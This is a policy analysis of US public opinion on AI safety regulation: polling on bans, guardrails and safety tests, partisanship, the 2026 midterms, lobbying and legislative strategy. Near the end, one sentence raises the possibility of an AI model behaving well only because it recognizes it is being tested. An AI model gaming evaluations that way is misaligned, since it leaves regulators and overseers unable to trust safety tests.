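The clearest evidence of how much support for a ban depends on the alternative comes from the AI Policy Institute, which asked the same people about the same ban twice. The ban would make it illegal to build any AI more powerful than existing systems until research proved it safe. Of the voters asked, 63% chose the ban over no regulation, and 21% chose it over guardrails. At least 42% therefore chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. The ban lost most of its supporters in every party and age group when the alternative was guardrails. In that comparison, 25% of voters without a college degree still chose the ban, compared with 13% of graduates.

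Support for a ban on superintelligence depends on whether the ban is permanent. Bryson Gillette asked about "superhuman AI", which would greatly exceed the best humans at nearly every mental task. Thirty percent of adults said nobody should ever develop it. About another third said companies should develop it only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. Counting both groups, a conditional ban had about twice as much support as a permanent one.

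Only 16% wanted superhuman AI developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Two-thirds of this group were men, so about 22% of men and 11% of women held this view. Its members were also younger, more Republican and more likely to live in big cities than the population. People who supported a permanent or conditional ban were ideologically similar to adults overall, although the survey predates the party gap that opened in 2026.

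### What acquiescence does to figures near 90%

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with whatever a pollster proposes. Some people agree to be polite, and others because they are hurrying or have no opinion and "yes" is the easiest answer. Pollsters can detect it by showing a statement to half of a sample and its opposite to the other half. If 70% of each half agree, many people must be agreeing with whatever they read.

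A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a share *a* of respondents agree with everything, while the rest agree only with what they believe. If both groups have the same real views, then

reported support = *a* + (1 − *a*) × real support.

YouGov asked two opposite questions about whether AI would surpass human intelligence, and the answers give a rough value for *a*, the share of people who agree with everything. One outcome seemed likely to 61% of people and the other to 54%. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% would have agreed with both if nobody changed their mind between the questions. If *a* is 15%, reported support of 86% means real support of about 84%, and 91% means about 89%. Even if *a* were 30%, reported support of 86% would still mean real support of 80%.

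Acquiescence matters more when reported support is just above half. With *a* at 15%, reported support of 55% would mean real support of 47%, which is less than a majority. Acquiescence could therefore produce a false majority for a more controversial policy, but it can't explain why nearly everyone supports guardrails.

Some of the answers about policy seem to reflect a tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 52% of people who said they worked on AI supported unrestricted development. But heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in that group, so at least some must have supported both.

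A bigger problem with figures near 90% is that the questions give people little reason to say no. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% to 86% agreed with each of three one-sided statements about controlling AI. When voters read arguments for and against eight other policies, support ranged from 55% to 71%. The wording probably explains some of this drop, but not all of it, because the policies also differed.

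Polls sponsored by advocates don't always exaggerate support. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found 71% in favor of required safety tests after presenting both sides, less than the 86% that Quinnipiac, a university pollster, found for independent standards.

### When safety might mean falling behind China

Quinnipiac's question about standards included a drawback, "even if it slows down AI development". But most Americans want development to slow down, so many of them would see that as a benefit. Losing the lead to China is a better test of support because most voters want to avoid it.

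Goddard reports that Politico's mid-September poll found people split on whether to slow AI development if the United States might fall behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. But in *Trump and AI*, a poll taken just as Politico was finishing its own, 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Opinion can't have changed that much in a day or two, but the questions differed. *Trump and AI* asked only which mattered more, without mentioning China, and people can sincerely prefer safety to innovation without preferring it to national security.

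*Trump and AI* doesn't name a sponsor. Its description of its sample is nearly identical to the AI Policy Institute's, but perhaps only because both used the same polling firm. Its result is at least believable, because Fox News found in May that 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of innovation. Safety did less well in the seven-country experiment, winning about 60% of direct comparisons, perhaps because people were judging whole proposals instead of two appealing words.

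Other polls that mentioned China gave very different results:

- In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development that managed risks to the United States, and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Balara.
- In a March 2026 poll by Napolitan News Service (2026), 43% thought that limited regulation was the bigger risk, while 33% thought that strict rules were, because they might let a country like China take the lead. The rest weren't sure.
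- Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April survey of 2,702 voters in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

Safety gets the most support when a poll question is vague about the tradeoff. Fox's respondents could choose careful development, which sounds sensible anyway, without accepting that China would win. Napolitan tied strict rules directly to losing the lead, and safety led by only 10 points. Politico asked about slowing down, which is more drastic than regulating, and found the public split.

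Republicans don't always put leading in AI ahead of safety. In Napolitan's poll, 48% of Republicans thought limited regulation was the bigger risk, compared with 42% of Democrats, though the difference could be due to chance. Swartz found that Republicans supported strict rules less than Democrats did, but that more Republicans favored such rules than opposed them. Both polls were taken before the warnings of summer 2026, and before Trump had to respond to AI companies' calls for a slowdown.

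An international agreement could reduce the disadvantage of slowing down, because the United States wouldn't have to do it alone. But this is one of the policies that divide the parties most. In May, 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI policy with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently, Fox News reported. Republicans were more favorable to shared standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll, where 49% supported them and 33% opposed them. An agreement that slowed China too would have to include China, and voters may be less willing to support that than the cooperation with allies that the institute emphasized.

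Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support limits on sharing AI software and hardware with countries such as China and Russia (72% versus 61%). These limits could make it harder for criminals or hostile governments to misuse American AI, but they wouldn't stop an American company from losing control of its own system.

### Policies ranked by breadth of support

Guardrails have the broadest support, with majorities in both parties and every age group. An off switch and a requirement to show that AI smarter than humans can be controlled before it is built have nearly as broad support, although both results come from an advocate's poll that used one-sided statements. Liability for harm to children also has strong support in both parties.

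Required safety tests and independent standards come next. Majorities in each party almost certainly support both, and support for tests holds up when people are reminded that they could slow innovation and give the government too much control. It is less certain that most young voters support these policies. Majorities in every party and age group support letting states regulate AI until Congress acts, though many of the same people would give up state rules in return for a federal law.

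Most Americans support slowing AI development, but only about half of Republicans clearly lean toward it, and the public is divided when a slowdown might mean losing America's lead. A halt needs Democrats' support to reach a majority, even when the only alternative offered is to keep building. Limits on building data centers also need Democrats' support to reach a majority. In the poll covered by 蕃新聞, 69% of Democratic voters and 43% of Republican voters supported them.

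Majorities in both parties prefer a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation at all, but no group prefers a ban to guardrails. Only 30% of adults supported a permanent ban on superintelligence in 2025. Campaigners for a ban therefore have to persuade people that guardrails wouldn't be enough.

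## What makes support for a safety policy last

Support for a safety policy is durable if the policy passes, survives a change of government and continues to be enforced. Two recent American policies failed at the later stages. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety lasted less than 15 months because Donald Trump could revoke it without a vote in Congress, and he did so on his first day back in office. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. Majorities of both parties in the House had voted for a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law, but Trump repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it.

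### Four mechanisms from political science

Voters often take their position from their party. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen had college students read about either a generous or a strict welfare plan. Liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the strict one when the description didn't mention the parties. Students who were told which party supported the plan tended to side with their own party whichever version they had read, and they attributed their view to the plan's details.

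Something similar may be happening with AI. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) tracks the share of people who view AI favorably minus the share who view it unfavorably. Among Republicans, this figure rose from −1 in September to +15 in early October, soon after Trump hosted AI executives and argued that their companies should "self-regulate". But it had been +17 in December 2025, so September may have been the unusual month. If each poll included about 350 Republicans, chance could also explain a change of this size.

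Opinion also tends to move against policy. Christopher Wlezien's *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) compares voters to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops once it is warm enough. In his model,

demand for more policy = preferred level of policy − current level.

Wlezien found that when American defense spending rose, fewer people wanted it to rise further, with a similar response for social programs. In early 2026, 65% of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. If Congress passed strict rules, that figure should fall even if nobody became less worried, and opponents of the rules would probably call the fall a backlash. But the response depends on people noticing what the government does, and Navigator Research found that 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about an executive order in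 which Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence".

A policy can also create its own defenders. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) traces how Social Security, the public pension, helped turn older Americans into one of the most politically active age groups. The program gave them income, time and a shared interest, and they protested when politicians proposed cuts.

AI safety rules have no natural defenders of this kind, because nobody knows that a test saved their life, while the companies paying for the tests know what they cost. A law could partly make up for this by giving other groups a stake in it. Independent testing firms would earn money from it, insurers would come to rely on its incident reports, and families could use it to sue when a chatbot harmed a child. These groups would have interests of their own, and a testing industry might defend tests that are profitable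 but easy to pass.

Finally, attention fades after a crisis. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described a cycle in which a dramatic event causes alarm and enthusiasm, people then realize how much a solution would cost, and interest declines until another issue replaces it. He thought this most likely when a problem directly hurts only a minority and when the arrangements that cause it benefit many people or a powerful few. Both conditions apply to AI in 2026, since the summer's incidents hurt few people and many use the technology. But Downs observed that agencies and programs created during the alarm usually outlast it. Passing a law while people are paying attention may therefore matter more than holding their attention afterwards.

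### How climate change became partisan

Climate change shows how far a concern can divide the parties. Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap analyzed ten years of Gallup polls in *The Politicization of Climate Change* (2011). In 2001 about 60% of Democrats and half of Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2010 about 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans thought so.

Support for climate policy also split by party. In 2008 both presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported a limit on emissions with tradable permits. A year later the House passed such a bill with only eight Republican votes, and the Senate never voted on it. When Congress passed large clean-energy subsidies in 2022, no Republican voted for them. In 2025 a Republican Congress cut short the subsidies for wind, solar and electric cars, even though much of the new investment had gone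 to Republican districts. The people who benefited from those subsidies couldn't save them, but the subsidies for nuclear power and batteries, which more Republicans liked, largely survived.

Support for AI safety policy could split along party lines as support for climate policy did, and faster, since the gap between liberals and conservatives in concern about extinction probably opened mostly in 2026. But most Republicans still want stricter regulation. Safety tests also have no cost that most voters would notice, whereas opponents of climate policy could point to higher fuel prices and lost jobs in coal towns. And the AI industry is divided, with Anthropic helping to fund candidates who favor stronger safeguards.

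### Neither party owns AI yet

Polls in 2026 differed on which party Americans trusted more on AI. Republicans led by 2 points, within the margin of error, in a New York Times/Siena poll (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A few days later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters. In late September, few adults in an AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

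The table gives the polls that published figures for both parties. The last column leaves out everyone who didn't choose a party.

| Dates (2026) | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone else | Democrats' share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 27–March 3 | The Washington Times, from NBC News | 19% | 20% | 61% | 49% |
| April 17–20 | Fox News | 51% | 46% | 3% | 53% |
| July 6–12 | Daniller and colleagues | 22% | 23% | 55% | 49% |
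| Released September 15 | Rothschild, from New York Times/Siena | 40% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| Released September 29 | Quinnipiac University Poll | 42% | 29% | 29% | 59% |
| October 1–5 | Navigator Research | 32% | 23% | 45% | 58% |
| October | Ipsos | 26% | 19% | 55% | 58% |

Much of the disagreement between the polls comes from how easily people could avoid choosing a party. In the NBC News poll, a third of voters called both parties inadequate and another quarter saw little difference between them, while nearly everyone in the Fox News poll picked a party. Someone with a slight preference would count as trusting a party in the Fox News poll but neither party in the NBC News poll.

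The rest seems to be a real change. Among people who chose a party, about half picked the Democrats in every poll up to September 15, and nearly 60% did in every poll after it. Between the two sets of polls, AI executives' call for a slowdown became national news and the president rejected it. Different firms ran the earlier and later polls, so some of the change could come from their methods. The best check would be for the New York Times and Siena to repeat their question.

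Democrats' later lead on AI was about the same as their overall lead, so it doesn't mean that they own the issue. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), they led by 13 points on AI and by 12 when voters said which party they wanted to control the House. On healthcare, an issue Democrats do own, they led by 24.

### What the midterms showed

Anger about data centers helped shape key races in November 2026, when Democrats won control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (PBS News, 2026) attributes the Democrats' win mainly to voters' exasperation with the president.

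AI companies and their allies tried to influence the election through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light national rules that would override state laws. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

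Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost, which suggests that their party mattered more than their position on AI. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

A Democratic primary in New York allowed a more direct comparison of positions on AI, because all the candidates were from one party. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future failed if its aim was to keep advocates of regulation out of Congress.

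Crypto accounted for $170 million of the $250 million that crypto and AI groups spent on the midterms, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the two industries' super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. White argues that these groups have influence largely because legislators fear them, so losing could weaken them in the next Congress too. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs were already changing tactics in October because of a backlash in both parties.

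### Lobbyists and officials' own beliefs

Public opinion may matter less than this implies. In *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI Industry*, Wilkins (2026) argues that fear of the industry's money stops politicians from acting on what voters want. In a Politico poll he cites, 62% of adults, including 55% of Republicans, said that if they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity, they would stop. Wilkins concludes that an anti-AI candidate would easily beat a pro-AI one, but that doesn't follow, because most people vote on other issues. The low priority voters give AI also makes it easier for lobbyists to get their way.

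The best-known evidence for this view is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which compared the outcomes of 1,779 policy proposals with what different groups wanted. Once they accounted for the views of affluent Americans and organized interest groups, the average citizen's views had almost no separate influence. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened less than half the time. Critics reply that middle-income and affluent people agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals, so the average citizen usually got the same result as the rich. That agreement doesn't help with AI safety if the strongest opposition comes from companies.

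Officials may also act on their own beliefs, and few surveys have asked what these are. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,028 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities, about half surveyed in spring 2022 and the rest a year later. Sixty-four percent agreed that the government should regulate AI, and 16% disagreed. Seventy-two percent thought rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair would benefit the country. The survey didn't cover extinction, but 56% expected AI to make a war between great powers more likely.

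Among these officials, Republicans and Democrats disagreed more about policy than about what AI would do. Republicans were about 0.7 points less favorable to regulation on a five-point scale. Their expectations of AI's effects differed significantly only for physical health and quality of life, and those gaps were about half as large. Politicians who agree about a danger can therefore still disagree about the response, and their voters may follow them.

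Officials' support for regulation also changed over time. It rose in both parties after ChatGPT's release, and by 2023 a majority of Republican officials supported regulation. Hatz and colleagues describe the Republican increase as much larger than the Democratic one, but the difference was not statistically significant in their regression. More than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so whoever briefs them, including companies, could influence their views.

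This survey is a reason to doubt that politicians resist AI regulation because they see no need for it, though it is three years old and local officials don't write federal law. Pressure from donors and party leaders better explains inaction in Washington. Strong public support for regulation can reduce that pressure only if legislators expect voters to punish them for ignoring public opinion.

### What could pass before 2029

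Trump remains president until January 2029 and opposes slowing AI development, although Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI. He can veto any bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, Friedman (2026) reports that Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats and cites a projection that gives them at least 258 House seats. If Democrats lost none of their own Senate seats, they have at least 54 of 100. They would need up to 6 Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and up to 13 senators and 32 House members to override a veto.

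Democrats considering a run for president in 2028 are making AI a campaign issue. In *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, Mills and Curi (2026) describe an analysis of 21 possible candidates, done for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that favors regulating technology. The candidates' posts about technology on X nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October, and their press releases about it nearly tripled. Most of this attention went to data centers and banning phones in schools, neither of which has much to do with catastrophe. Rothschild reported that Democrats still lacked a common plan in September. Republicans are also divided, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, is among the most outspoken supporters of state AI rules despite the president's position.

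The most drastic proposal in Congress comes from the left. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. If prominent Republicans don't join the sponsors, Republican voters could turn against the bill because of who sponsors it.

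An example with invented figures shows why support in both parties matters. Policy A has the support of 90% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans. Policy B has 75% and 70%. The two parties have equal numbers of voters, so the national figures are

A: (90 + 45) ÷ 2 = 67.5%

B: (75 + 70) ÷ 2 = 72.5%.

A would be the more popular policy nationally only if Democrats made up more than 62.5% of these voters.

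Suppose the Senate has 54 Democrats and 46 Republicans, and each senator supports a policy if most of their party's voters in their state do. Within each party, support is spread evenly across its senators' states, from 10 points below the party's average to 10 points above. The table also shows what happens if a Republican president opposes both policies and Republican voters' support falls by 15 points in every state.

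| Invented figures | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| National support | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| Republican senators in favor | about 11 | 46 |
| All senators in favor | about 65 | 100 |
| National support after the president objects | 60% | 65% |
| Republican senators in favor after he objects | 0 | about 34 |
| All senators in favor after he objects | 54 | about 88 |

National support for the two policies differs by 5 points, both before and after the president objects. But policy A falls from 65 votes to 54, too few to overcome a filibuster, while policy B keeps enough votes to override a veto. Policy A would also be easy to repeal after a change of government, because a Republican majority could do so without upsetting most Republican voters. In the polls, limits on data centers resemble policy A, and required safety tests resemble policy B.

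Real senators also listen to donors, leaders and the voters most likely to vote in primaries, so B would get fewer votes than the example suggests. Compromise loses senators support among some of those voters. Daniller and colleagues found that 58% of people planning to vote Republican in 2026, and 52% of those planning to vote Democratic, preferred candidates who push hard for their own side's policies over those who seek common ground. Voters who preferred the harder push were also more engaged.

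### Narrow rules now or drastic rules in a crisis

Rules that both parties already support, such as safety tests and incident reporting, could pass soonest and are the hardest to repeal. They would give the government trained staff, records of what has gone wrong and contacts at AI companies before anyone urgently needs them. By Downs's account, the agencies that enforce these rules would probably survive after the public stops paying attention.

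However, these policies might not prevent a catastrophe. A required test does little good if the company can release an AI model that fails it, or if the model behaves well only because it recognizes the test. Passing a weak law could also make a stronger one less likely, since the thermostat model predicts that people will demand less once the government has acted.

People who favor preparing for a crisis think that only a disaster can make drastic limits possible, and that Congress will then adopt whatever proposals are ready. The Patriot Act supports their case. Officials had sought some of its surveillance powers for years, and it became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, having passed the Senate 98 to 1. Many of those powers lasted under presidents of both parties. The act also shows the danger of this approach, because legislators had little time to read it before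 they passed it.

Waiting for a crisis is a much worse strategy for AI than for terrorism. The first disaster large enough to change politics might be one that people can't recover from. A smaller one could divide the parties instead of uniting them, with one blaming the companies and the other blaming China. If the public calms down within months, supporters of a drastic law would have only that long to pass it.

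Congress should therefore start with the rules both parties support, and write them to tighten as evidence of danger grows. A law could require independent safety tests and automatically forbid the release, or even the further training, of any system that fails a test for escaping human control. Legislators would then be voting for safety tests with the stricter limit already included. Supporters of a ban could meanwhile draft a complete bill and look for Republican sponsors before a crisis, while there is time to find the bill's mistakes.

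The TikTok case also suggests letting states and injured people sue to enforce a safety law, because if only the federal government can enforce it, a president who dislikes the law can do nothing. Allowing these lawsuits as well would keep some enforcement going, but companies would resist this more than the tests themselves, and some Republicans who support testing might vote against it.
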